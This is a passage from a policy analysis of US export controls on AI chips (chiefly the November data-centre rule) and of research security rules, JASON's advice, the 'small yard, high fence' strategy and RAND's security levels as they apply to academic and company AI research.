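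The new rule narrows that opening by regulating the chips in the data centre. Sellers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Morrison Foerster sets out the main details:

- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation.
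- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- A data centre that takes on such customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence.
- Data centres that already served them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

An H100 or H800 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on a cluster 2.7 times that size. A company just below the limit could still run serious experiments and repeat V3's training in about five months, but a run 25 times as large would take more than ten years, which in practice rules it out.

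The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case. It now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to companies in these countries that are headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sender reports them.

According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. These include sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100. The exporter must show, among other things, that American customers have enough supply.

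### Moonshot's search for chips

The rule immediately affected Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models in December 2026. In the week the rule was announced, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was worth about 27 times the rental cost of V3's final run. Moonshot had reason to want the chips, because its next major model would be significantly larger than Kimi K3, according to a report relayed by Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

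If losing overseas chips doubled the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year, the average age of its newest major model would rise from three months to six. A model falls further behind the leaders each month until its successor appears, so Moonshot would be about three months further behind on average, all else being equal. That would roughly double the gap Raschka measured. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the effect.

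Moonshot may well keep some access to chips, because it seems to have looked for them in many places. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes enquiries in Europe, mainly about chips for serving its models but also about training clusters. The new rule applies in Europe too. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) covers a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers in China containing banned chips, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, with the power of perhaps 600 H800s.

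In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios considered this a breach of export rules. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken those rules, but renting the Thai chips probably didn't in itself, under the guidance that applied at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable.

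### Whether the rule affects universities

The bureau's summary of the rule lists an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but none for academic research. The summary uses Chinese "companies" in some places and "entities" in others, and "entities" would include universities. The rule would therefore probably apply to a Chinese university that wanted to rent a thousand H100s abroad.

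Few academic projects need enough computing power to reach the threshold. But the threshold appears to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so a university renting eight chips from a commercial provider could lose access to them because of what larger customers rent there. A Chinese student at a Swiss university should be unaffected, since the rule depends on where the organisation has its headquarters, not on the user's nationality. American university clusters also seem to fall outside the rule, because nobody exports their chips.

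The rule may affect universities in the five newly restricted countries most. A supplier now appears to need a licence to send advanced chips to a university in Singapore or São Paulo, even if no Chinese organisation will use them. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

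## What US research security rules protect

The November rule on chips applies to hardware, while US research security rules apply mostly to people. They mainly govern what researchers must tell the government about their foreign ties. A professor who applies for a federal grant has to list any foreign jobs and funding, but can still publish the finished training recipe for anyone to read, including people in China.

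### What researchers and universities have to do

Most of these rules come from the 2021 memorandum NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Congressional Research Service sorts them into five groups.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Senior and key people on a grant application | A list of posts and of all current and expected support, including free laboratory space, equipment or students |
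| Talent programmes | Some federal staff, and researchers on grants | Federal staff may not join foreign talent programmes; researchers must disclose any they belong to and may not join "malign" ones |
| Training | Some federal staff, and researchers on grants | A course in research security |
| Security programmes | Institutions that receive over $50 million a year in federal science funding | Cybersecurity, travel security, and training that includes export control |
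| Information sharing | The National Science Foundation (NSF) | A centre that helps universities to assess risks |

A foreign talent programme is a government scheme to recruit scientists who work abroad, often by offering a salary, a laboratory or a title. The CHIPS and Science Act treats a programme as malign if it has a sponsor in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and requires recruits to do certain things, such as hide the arrangement from an American employer or hand over non-public data without permission.

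A researcher who knowingly leaves something off the forms may lose the grant, and in serious cases all federal funding. The agency can also refer the case to its inspector general or to the police.

The security programmes have been slow to arrive. In July 2024, the White House science office issued guidelines that gave agencies six months to submit plans and up to six more to put them into effect. Universities have another 18 months after that, until about the start of 2027. NSF's SECURE centre has $67 million over five years to advise them, but Donovan notes that it doesn't investigate anyone or handle classified information.

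None of these rules restricts what a researcher may publish. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if the rules keep any information from foreign readers, they do so indirectly.

### How three agencies screen research

The Defense Department mainly screens researchers, checking the senior members of a proposed project for involvement in talent programmes, foreign funding and ties to listed institutions. One list, named after section 1286 of the 2019 defence act, covers foreign institutions that the department links to improper technology transfer or to talent programmes. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, objects that Defense-funded researchers could often still work with Chinese organisations on other government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

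Energy Department experts identify critical areas of emerging technology and judge how sensitive the work in each one is. JASON found that keeping such a scheme up to date takes a lot of labour. *Containment Breach*, from the same House committee, faults the department for not setting up a research security office until 2023.

The CHIPS and Science Act required NSF to have its own research security review process by 24 May 2024 (Taylor, 2024, *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls*). NSF announced its process, called TRUST, that June. Reviewers look at the researchers' current foreign posts and funding, whether they have failed to disclose anything, and foreseeable uses of the work that could affect national security. Only the last check concerns the research itself. NSF chose quantum research for the first trial and planned to add other key technologies, including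 AI, later.

### The position in late 2026

Some members of Congress want to go much further. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked with organisations it called hostile during the previous five years. The House included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. The law does contain a narrower rule, section 215. According to AAU, which represents leading research universities, this section extends limits on Defense Department funding for fundamental research with certain academic institutions and continues a ban on funding anyone who receives support from an institution on the 1286 list.

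In October 2026 the House Select Committee on China called on Congress to pass the SIRA Act, which would restrict federally funded work with listed organisations across all agencies (*How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

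The Pentagon didn't wait for new laws before ordering 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk their federal funding, according to Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. On 19 October the department announced that all 30 had cut ties with "foreign entities of concern", and counted more than 80 actions connected with ending them. That count shows that universities respond to threats to their funding, but not whether any of the ties had been leaking anything.

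### Which leaks the rules touch

No research security rule stops a university group from publishing a training recipe. The rules might apply to a professor who secretly sold one to a foreign laboratory before publication, but the laboratory could usually get most of it free by waiting for the paper. The most valuable recipes belong to companies that pay for their own research, and the rules don't apply to that research.

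Unpublished code and data have a little more protection. Better cybersecurity at a large university makes it harder to copy files from a laboratory's servers, and the ban on malign talent programmes covers deals in which a researcher hands over non-public data. But the Congressional Research Service notes that federal agencies must require publications from research they fund, and the data supporting those publications, to be freely available without an embargo.

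The rules protect know-how best, because they apply to people. A professor who runs a second laboratory in China every summer teaches its staff things that aren't in any paper, and has to disclose the arrangement or give up federal money. But the disclosure requirement covers only senior and key personnel. A doctoral student who spends three years learning how to rescue failed training runs often doesn't qualify, and neither do most visiting scholars. The rules also don't stop anyone from taking a job abroad when the grant ends.

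Disclosure can also reveal a foreign funder who sees results early, but only if the researcher knows who is paying. Some of the British academics in the MI5 case apparently didn't know. The disclosure rules don't cover conference reviewing or seminars, which also let people see results early.

The rules barely cover compute. An American researcher who gets free chip time from a Chinese university would have to report it as support, but that compute is coming into the United States. A visitor with an account on an American university's cluster has nothing comparable to report. The national laboratories, which run some of the country's largest research computers, are stricter, and Donovan notes that they check outside users' affiliations much as agencies check those of grant applicants.

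### Whether the rules protect ideas

Donovan argues that NSPM-33 protects the government's money from people but doesn't protect ideas from foreign appropriation, because a rejected applicant can take the idea elsewhere.

Refusing a grant probably does little to protect the idea in the application, which the applicant already has, but it can affect who gets the results of the later research. An applicant usually has a plan and a few early results, and the grant pays for the years of experiments that show whether the plan works. If the researcher has a hidden second employer in China, that employer may see the failed runs, the working code and the final settings as they appear. Refusing the grant, or making the researcher choose between the two jobs, prevents American money from producing those results for both employers. The researcher may still choose China and find funding there.

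Disclosure rules also make it riskier to hide foreign ties. A foreign government that wants to steer American research quietly has to find somebody willing to lie on a federal form, and to repeat the lie every year once agencies have fully adopted the new forms. Prosecutors can prove a false statement much more easily than espionage, particularly when the research was going to be published anyway. When a researcher does declare a relationship, the university can ask what the foreign partner expects in return and keep the two projects apart.

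With its October report, the House Select Committee on China released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general, which contain some evidence of concealment. They describe undisclosed posts and pay from Chinese institutions, and researchers who repeatedly failed to make disclosures, in some cases over several years and at more than one institution. The committee argues that careless paperwork can't explain such cases and that universities can't be left to police themselves. The records come from cases that investigators had already selected, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

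Michael Shannon, a former government investigator quoted in Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, estimates that 95% of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75–80% of those have failed to report something. Most of these omissions are paperwork errors, but Shannon considers 3–5% deliberate. Out of 1,000 researchers, over 700 would have failed to report something, about 20 to 40 of them on purpose. The figures are rough and come from Shannon's employer, which sells risk assessments, but they suggest that an agency that treated every omission as a sign of spying would nearly always be wrong.

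The penalties can be severe. Donovan reports that 119 scientists, almost half of those the National Institutes of Health investigated, lost their jobs. Some researchers who falsified results went back to their laboratories, though Donovan thinks falsification does more damage to science. When the Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022, a senior official admitted that the programme had helped give the impression that people with ties to China faced a lower standard for prosecution.

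Restrictions also reduce what Americans can learn from China. Simon and Wagner (2025), writing for the Quincy Institute, argue that blanket limits cut Americans off from the most advanced research now that China leads in much of science. They would rather build on the science agreement the two countries renewed in December 2024, which requires reciprocity in research. Donovan adds that the SAFE Research Act would let China force Americans out of a large international project by having a Chinese researcher join it.

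JASON accepts part of the case for caution about China, noting that the Chinese government directs basic research towards military needs and has closed off some scientific information. In 2023, for example, a major Chinese academic database cut off parts of its service to 1,600 institutions outside the mainland. An American who works with a Chinese laboratory may therefore learn less than the laboratory does. This argument is weaker in AI because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and methods.

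There is little evidence on whether the rules work. The National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) describes a May 2025 workshop where participants were still discussing what data the agencies would need, such as where researchers go when their funding ends. Counting prosecutions wouldn't settle the question, because violations that the rules deter never become cases. Donovan wants an independent analysis of costs and benefits before the government adds more rules.

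### JASON's advice

NSF has asked JASON for advice on research security several times. In 2019 JASON found that concern about the Chinese government's conduct was justified, but recommended responding with greater openness about researchers' commitments. It wanted NSF to treat an undisclosed conflict of interest as a breach of research integrity, whichever country was involved. It advised against creating new kinds of controlled unclassified information (CUI) to restrict areas of fundamental research.

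The 2024 report went into how NSF might find the few sensitive projects among the many that aren't. JASON advised against lists of sensitive fields, because projects in the same field can carry very different risks. Quantum sensors, for instance, include clocks and gravity meters at every stage from theory to working device, and even a very precise clock may have no special military use if it is too big or needs too much power. JASON proposed this process instead:

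1. The applicant describes the likely uses of the work, and indicates whether it might affect national security.
2. If it might, the applicant also estimates how close the technology is to practical use and what it would add to published work.
3. An NSF programme officer checks the answers before the proposal goes to reviewers, with help from staff who understand national security.
4. If the project is sensitive, NSF, the applicant and the university agree on protective measures in proportion to the risk.

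A project counts as sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". For most such projects, JASON would use mild measures that leave researchers free to publish, such as extra training, more frequent reports or better computer security. It would reserve formal controls, such as approval before publication or a ban on certain participants, for far fewer projects. Those controls end a project's exemption as fundamental research, which creates problems under export law.

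JASON is cautious mainly because nobody can tell early on what research will be good for. Physicists once hoped to build invisibility cloaks from specially structured materials. The cloaks proved impractical at any useful size, but the design and manufacturing methods helped to produce better antennas for 5G phones. If the government had restricted the work because of its military promise, engineers might have taken longer to find this use, and money might have gone to the original idea for longer.

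Reviewing AI research project by project makes more sense than setting one rule for the whole field, since "language models" covers both a study of how children's stories affect a model's answers and a system for finding flaws in power-station software. The timing of reviews suits AI less well. JASON expected technologies to take years and a lot of money to get from concept to use, and thought a review every three to five years was a good starting point. An AI group can discover a useful training method halfway through a grant and put it into a working model within weeks. A review of the proposal would miss the method, and by the next review it would probably be out of date.

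JASON also advised NSF to ask whether a restriction would give the United States a real advantage. Controls make the most sense where the country is clearly ahead and can slow down without losing its lead. If the race is close, controls may slow American researchers more than anyone else. The best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best closed American models on general tests, so AI looks like a close race, at least for the kind of work universities do.

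### What controls cost

A university that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) has to keep it in a controlled space, stop unauthorised people from overhearing discussions of it, and use printers that don't store what they print. Its computers must meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements. Some universities refuse any grant with such conditions, because students on the project couldn't discuss their work freely.

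JASON estimated the expense from figures for the University of Oklahoma, in a passage that Donovan quotes:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Warehouse-type building for CUI experiments | $2 million to build |
| Office building secure enough for classified work | $7 million to build |
| Both buildings, averaged over their lifetimes | $1–2 million a year |
| Security and compliance staff, equal to four full-time people | $1 million a year |

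JASON concluded that security might roughly double the cost of a research programme, adding $1–3 million a year to an existing $1–3 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $3 million would buy an AI group 1.5 million chip-hours, slightly more than Ai2 used to train its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1.

The doubling is probably near the top of the range. One of the buildings was suitable for classified work, which needs stronger protection than CUI, and a university with several controlled programmes could use the same buildings and staff for all of them. An AI group may also need secure servers more than it needs a warehouse. But the costs are mostly fixed, so they are hardest to bear for universities with only one small project. JASON worried that such universities would give up this kind of research, leaving fewer people working on the subjects the government cares about most.

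JASON thought CUI controls were unlikely to stop a capable, determined rival from getting the information. It called CUI "a rather blunt and ineffective tool" for research security in general, but accepted that it might suit a few especially sensitive projects.

### Digital Science's count of short stays

On 13 October 2026 the research technology company Digital Science announced a study of about 1.9 million researchers with US affiliations, drawn from more than 3 million federally supported publications between 2016 and 2025. Its author, Xueying Han, compared the affiliations in these publications with lists of restricted organisations kept by the United States and its allies. Of the researchers who had been affiliated with both a restricted organisation and a US institution, 48.2% had held the US affiliation for 24 months or less. The company counts 14,549 researchers with such short-term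 affiliations.

If those 14,549 people are the 48.2%, the whole group contains about 30,000 people, or 1.6% of the researchers in the study. Han is concerned that the disclosure rules may miss them. While researchers are in the United States, their official affiliation is usually the American host, so an earlier post at a restricted university may not appear on any form. Han recommends that institutions screen all researchers in the same way, examine sensitive projects more closely, and in some cases require a gap between leaving a restricted organisation and joining a project.

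This is a gap in the rules, but an affiliation isn't evidence of a leak. It shows only that an author listed an institution on a paper, not what the author worked on, saw or took home. Several of the restricted organisations are large Chinese universities with thousands of staff in ordinary subjects. Papers also come out months or years after the work, so publication dates can be a poor guide to when someone was at an institution. A researcher who spent five years at an American university but published only in the last two might look like a short-term visitor.

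The 48.2% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all foreign researchers stayed for two years or less, which the company's announcement doesn't include. Postdoctoral jobs often last about two years, and many visiting posts last one. The figure would mean very little if the share for all foreign researchers were 45%, but it would be striking if that share were 10%.

Digital Science sells Dimensions, the database used in the study. It advertises a research security version to government agencies with the warning that "the threat is real and the stakes are high", so it has an interest in more screening. Digital Science also supplied the data for a House committee report on federally funded work with Chinese military-linked organisations, so the report and the study are not independent evidence. But some of Han's findings are less helpful to sales. Overall exposure was "modest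 and declining", and the share of federally supported publications with a restricted affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025. The rules may have contributed to that fall, as may the pandemic, visa refusals and the growing number of Chinese scientists who train at home.

### Britain's approach

For a 2025 study of academic AI research in Britain, Alan Turing Institute researchers reviewed existing literature and interviewed people in universities and government. They found that academics are under pressure to publish, often know little about the threat, and may see security checks as a burden on academic freedom. These findings can help explain why academics neglect security, but the study's methods couldn't measure how often anything leaks.

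The study recommended that the British government regularly advise universities on which foreign institutions are risky partners, and that universities share what they learn about partners instead of each repeating the same checks. It also recommended making security training a condition of grants, much as the United States does. Its proposal for a standard risk assessment before AI research is published has no general counterpart in the American rules. The assessment would make authors consider what a paper reveals, even when everyone who worked on it has declared all their foreign ties.

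British academics have similar complaints to their American colleagues. A University of Manchester report found that tighter security can discourage international collaboration, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026). A pre-publication check might add to the problem if universities used it to delay every paper with a foreign co-author. The check would do less harm if most papers needed only the sentence or two that JASON suggested for ordinary NSF proposals.

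## "Small yard, high fence" applied to AI research

JASON wanted the government to judge research one project at a time. Under the "small yard, high fence" strategy, the government instead picks a few critical technologies, guards them strictly and leaves the rest open. An early version of the phrase was about scientific research, though most people now connect it with computer chips.

### Where the phrase came from

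The complaint behind the phrase goes back at least to 1982, when the National Academies' Corson panel looked at the Militarily Critical Technologies List, a reference for export control officials. The list ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was secret, so some exporters couldn't consult it. The panel wanted a far shorter list of only the truly critical technologies.

In October 2002, as the US government tightened security after the September 11 attacks, the presidents of the National Academies issued a statement asking federal agencies to consider how to apply the principle of "high fences around narrow areas", according to Laser Focus World's *Balancing science and security*. The statement also opposed vague categories of "sensitive but unclassified" information, in a passage quoted in the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007). The presidents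 thought such categories left scientists and officials unsure what to restrict.

The Obama administration used a similar image for arms exports in 2010. *Gates Pushes Arms Export Fixes* (2010) reports that Bill Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, proposed higher walls around fewer things. On 20 April Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced a plan to concentrate on "crown jewel" technology (Abramson, *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*). A White House fact sheet from the same day gave the goal as "to build high walls around a smaller yard" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Arms manufacturers had pressed for faster licensing for years, so controlling fewer items mattered at least as much as tightening controls on the rest.

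In an essay written around the end of 2018, Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks credited Gates with the phrase "small yard, high fence" and recommended the approach for competition with China. Majalla carried the essay as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. Officials would identify which technologies mattered most to national security and in which ones China was furthest behind, because China had the most reason to steal those.

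Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase official policy. In a speech on 16 September, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, as it had previously tried to do. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A month later, just after the government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, he gave another speech, also published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He noted that think tanks and universities had discussed "small yard, high fence" for years, and said, "We are now implementing it."

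Sullivan (April 2023) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* that the controls covered a narrow slice of technology and a few countries that wanted to challenge the United States militarily. He denied that they amounted to a "technology blockade".

The two aims of 2022 are hard to reconcile. If the goal is the largest possible lead, almost anything that helps a rival catch up could belong in the yard.

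### The case for a small yard

A government has a limited number of inspectors, engineers and intelligence officers. If they have to watch thousands of items, they will watch most of them badly. The White House argued in the 2010 fact sheet that the broad scope of export controls made it harder to protect the items that mattered.

A small yard works best around what Sullivan called chokepoints. A good chokepoint is something a rival needs, can't soon make for itself and can buy from only a few suppliers. Controlling it can slow the rival's whole programme, while scientists elsewhere go on publishing, hiring foreigners and checking each other's results. Allies are also more likely to join in if the controls are narrow and have an obvious military purpose. Their support matters because a control fails if another country sells the same thing.

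The argument implies that almost all university AI research belongs outside the fence. It would be a mistake to assign scarce security staff to papers that anyone can read when they could be stopping large shipments of restricted chips to front companies.

The policy's weak point is its boundary, because buyers look for ways around the fence and each one they find gives officials a reason to move the fence outwards. The November rule on chips rented abroad is an example. The yard can end up large even if each extension is sensible.

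### What became of the strategy

After a new round of chip controls on 2 December 2024, CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* described a significant expansion of the restrictions. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that a targeted effort has gradually spread to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries.

Critics say the controls provoked China into restricting rare earth exports, cost American chipmakers revenue they would have spent on research, and pushed China to make its own chips sooner. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* sets out these objections to rebut them. Others thought the yard was too small from the start. When Brookings collected reactions to Sullivan's 2023 speech, Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass wrote that the United States needed to decouple from China, not just reduce particular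 risks.

The Trump administration has eased the rules on some chip sales to China and on closed model weights, but tightened those on chips in foreign data centres. As of late 2026, the yard consists mainly of hardware and still excludes published AI research. It is not small, but it is not growing steadily either.

### Four questions for each asset

Whether any AI research belongs in the yard depends on exactly what the fence would protect. The test below is this reference's own synthesis, though its first question resembles the Corson panel's condition about other sources of a technology.

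| Asset | Does the holder alone have it? | Can the holder guard it while research goes on? | How long does it stay valuable? | Can the recipient use it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipes | Often only briefly | Partly at a company, hardly at a university that publishes | Weeks or months for one method, perhaps a year for a whole recipe | Yes, with enough chips and engineers | Guard at leading companies |
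| Unpublished code and data | Often for data, less often for code | Yes | Months for most code, often years for data | Data fairly easily, infrastructure code less so | Guard selected files |
| Know-how | No, several companies have it | Barely, because people can leave | Years | Yes, in a well-equipped laboratory | Keep the people |
| Early sight of results | Until another group finds or posts them | Partly | Weeks or months for most AI results | Only if already prepared | Leave outside, except for dangerous results |
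| Compute | Largely, together with allies | Yes | Years | Almost at once | Guard |

A single weakness can be enough to keep an asset out of the yard. A secret that lasts ten years is a poor candidate if nobody can guard it, and even a perfectly guarded secret has little value if three other groups have it.

**Training recipes** vary in how much protection they justify. A single trick, like the ones ByteDance's researchers found when they tried to match DeepSeek, may not stay secret long enough to justify spending much on protecting it. A leading company's whole recipe is more worth protecting, because the company keeps improving it and the best Chinese laboratories have the chips and staff to use it. For a university group, the second question is enough to decide, since the group plans to publish its recipe anyway.

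**Code and data** are easier to guard, because a team can work with files on a locked server without handing out copies. But not all of them are worth guarding. Keeping a popular piece of research code secret does little good if several similar versions are online, but a carefully cleaned dataset or a record of millions of users' conversations may be impossible for outsiders to rebuild.

**Know-how** scores well on the last two questions and badly on the first two. Several American companies, and some Chinese ones, employ people who can rescue a failing training run. The only way to restrict that skill is to control where those people go, which would drive some of them away. Offering them higher salaries or green cards would probably protect more of it.

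**Early access to results** loses most of its value when the preprint appears. Universities can still ask grant reviewers to keep proposals confidential, but that is ordinary good practice and doesn't require national restrictions. An unpublished weakness in widely used encryption, by contrast, may stay usable for years.

**Compute** best suits the "small yard, high fence" approach. A chip is a physical object with a serial number, and a rival can use it within days of plugging it in. The case for restricting chips may weaken, however, because Huawei already sells AI chips called Ascend, and every restriction on American chips gives Chinese developers another reason to buy them.

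The test measures how well a fence could preserve a lead. It doesn't cover secrets that need protection for other reasons, such as patients' records.

### Where to put the fence

In October 2022, Sullivan's position was roughly to put the fence around chips and not ideas. The new restrictions covered advanced chips, the tools for making them and supercomputing. The four questions support this position, but published ideas slowly weaken a fence around chips. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for training every eight months, then in a year a cluster of 760 chips, about the new limit for data centres serving Chinese customers, could do work that takes about 2,150 chips today. The leaders' models will have improved too, so the cluster's owner may be no closer to the frontier. But a government that wants to keep a rival below a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design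 a certain weapon, has to keep lowering the limit.

Donovan would put the fence around the small amount of research that needs secrecy, by classifying it, and leave everything else open. Researchers would then know clearly which side of the fence they were on, but it would leave out companies' secrets, which are the most valuable ones. The National Academies' Corson panel pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act gives the government a unique power to control information about nuclear weapons, and that another law lets it keep patent applications secret. Congress has passed nothing like the Atomic Energy Act for AI.

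The fence could go around the leading companies' algorithmic insights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists some 400 research questions, including how developers could secure their algorithmic secrets and how governments could promote this. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much more capable than people would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it any time soon. They want countries to build the means to halt frontier AI development together, and eventually to use them.

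Inspectors enforcing a halt can count chips, but they can't stop people from thinking of better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, three years of progress would make each chip about 23 times as useful for training. A limit that was safe at the start of a halt could be far too generous by the end, and anyone with hidden chips could use every published improvement. A lasting halt would therefore probably need limits on publishing training methods, and perhaps on the research itself.

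This fence would keep the secrets from everybody, including other American companies, so it is quite unlike a fence meant to preserve an American lead. It also has serious drawbacks. Safety researchers need to know how models work too, and a ban on publication in one country would do little while DeepSeek and ByteDance kept posting their methods. In the United States, the Constitution also limits how far the government can restrain scientific communication, as the Corson panel noted. These drawbacks may look acceptable to someone who shares Barnett and Scher's view of the danger, but they are much too great for someone worried only about losing a few months' lead to China.

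The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) rejects the idea that officials can pick out critical technologies and restrict them one by one. It describes AI as a platform, a shared base on which people build many other things. Restricting the platform affects medical software as well as weapons. Private companies now develop much of the technology, and the report finds that foreign competitors increasingly succeed by copying the American way of organising research rather than by stealing its results. It still supports protecting particular military uses of AI, even where the underlying technology stays open.

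The committee recommends that officials first identify who is trying to use a technology against the United States, and how, and then choose a response. Before awarding a grant, agencies would decide whether the work belonged in an open or a restricted setting, and anyone who wanted a restriction would have to justify it. The restriction would apply to that grant, not to the whole university.

This is close to JASON's later advice, and it suits university research well. But one of the committee's premises no longer holds for the leading AI companies. In 2022 it called AI a notable example of a technology with "limited infrastructure barriers", which is still true for a student fine-tuning a small model. Frontier AI now depends on a few kinds of very expensive hardware, so a short list of chips can work better than the committee's general argument would suggest.

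Caroline Wagner and Denis Simon propose "smart openness", a policy between unrestricted exchange and separation. They would continue scientific cooperation with China and manage its risks through agreed terms, above all reciprocity. An American group that shared its data could then expect to see its partner's. These terms would be difficult to enforce because it is hard to verify that a laboratory has shared all its data. The policy's strength is that it accounts for what Americans gain from the exchange, which a fence around American knowledge does not.

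### What a high fence costs

RAND's security levels give companies an idea of what it would take to guard their algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five cumulative levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last. The budgets below are for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, encrypted disks, monitoring of important devices |
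| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Shares sensitive research only with teams that need it; trains staff in security |
| 3 | Ten experts with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Sorts research into formal compartments; watches for unusual behaviour; bans personal devices |
| 4 | A hundred experts with a year and $10 million, backed by a state | Disconnects sensitive work from outside networks; restricts travel; reviews publications |
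| 5 | A thousand experts with years and $1 billion, on a state's top-priority operation | Vets staff to government standards; bans remote work; may house staff on site |

The researchers consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. The specialists answered yes or no to whether each kind of attacker could carry out a given attack and whether the proposed defences would work. The team turned these answers into scores, looked for levels where the defence seemed too weak or stronger than necessary, and adjusted them. The final list has 44 methods of attack. Six are not in RAND's earlier work on stolen weights, including getting an employee to talk and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

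These are expert judgements, not measurements of how often the defences succeed. Even at level 5, the study says only that one could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations. The specialists broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2 and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about the expensive physical measures. Most of those from the intelligence world thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

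At level 3, staff begin to notice the security restrictions. Engineers can enter a compartment only if they are on its access list, and they sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each one. Software tracks information passing between compartments, and nobody may plug in a memory stick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could still do this within a recognisable corporate structure.

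Level 4 affects employees' personal lives as well as their work. They must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and work remotely only from approved places. Opening the most sensitive material requires two people. The company also bans AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's computers. A large AI developer could run its own assistant instead, but a smaller laboratory might lose one of its most useful tools.

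At level 5, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most secret compartments. This is particularly awkward in AI, where a researcher often has to combine one team's knowledge of data with another's knowledge of training. The company may need several years and help from the government to build the facilities and vet the staff.

Such measures could quickly become self-defeating. If level 4 slowed a company's research by 20%, the company would lose about 2.4 months of progress in a year. If its rivals were developing their own methods, the restrictions would have to delay them by at least 2.4 months for the company to keep its lead, and by as much again the following year. The best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The company would lose less of its lead if its rivals depended on copying, because slowing its research would then slow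 theirs too.

### Why a university can't go to the upper levels

RAND wrote its security levels for companies, but they also show where security becomes incompatible with an open university. Level 1 and most of level 2 would do little harm to openness, because a group can encrypt its laptops and keep a draft private until the paper is ready.

Even at level 3, a doctoral student who had signed a compartment agreement couldn't explain a surprising result to a friend in the next office, and might struggle to find thesis examiners. The main problem at level 4 is the review of publications, because the work may lose its fundamental research exemption if reviewers can stop the group from publishing. At level 5, the vetting would probably exclude many of the foreign students and researchers American AI groups depend on.

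A university can still do secret work off campus. The National Academies suggest restricted centres near campus, government laboratories or joint centres with companies. Moving the work out of the university protects it, but also prevents most students from learning from it.

Restrictions can also hide flaws from the people who imposed them. The National Research Council describes research on networks of small wireless sensors, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding at universities in the mid-1990s. DARPA later moved to classify or otherwise restrict the technology, and academic work on its security uses dwindled. The National Science Foundation then funded open projects with scientific uses, which revealed limitations in the original military concept. The account reflects the universities' side of the argument, but it is a good example of restrictions excluding people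 who could have helped.

### What comes back from China

In 1982 the National Academies' Corson panel noted that American openness gave the United States access to Soviet science in many key areas, although more information flowed out than in. In AI today, the United States gets much more information back than it did from Soviet science.

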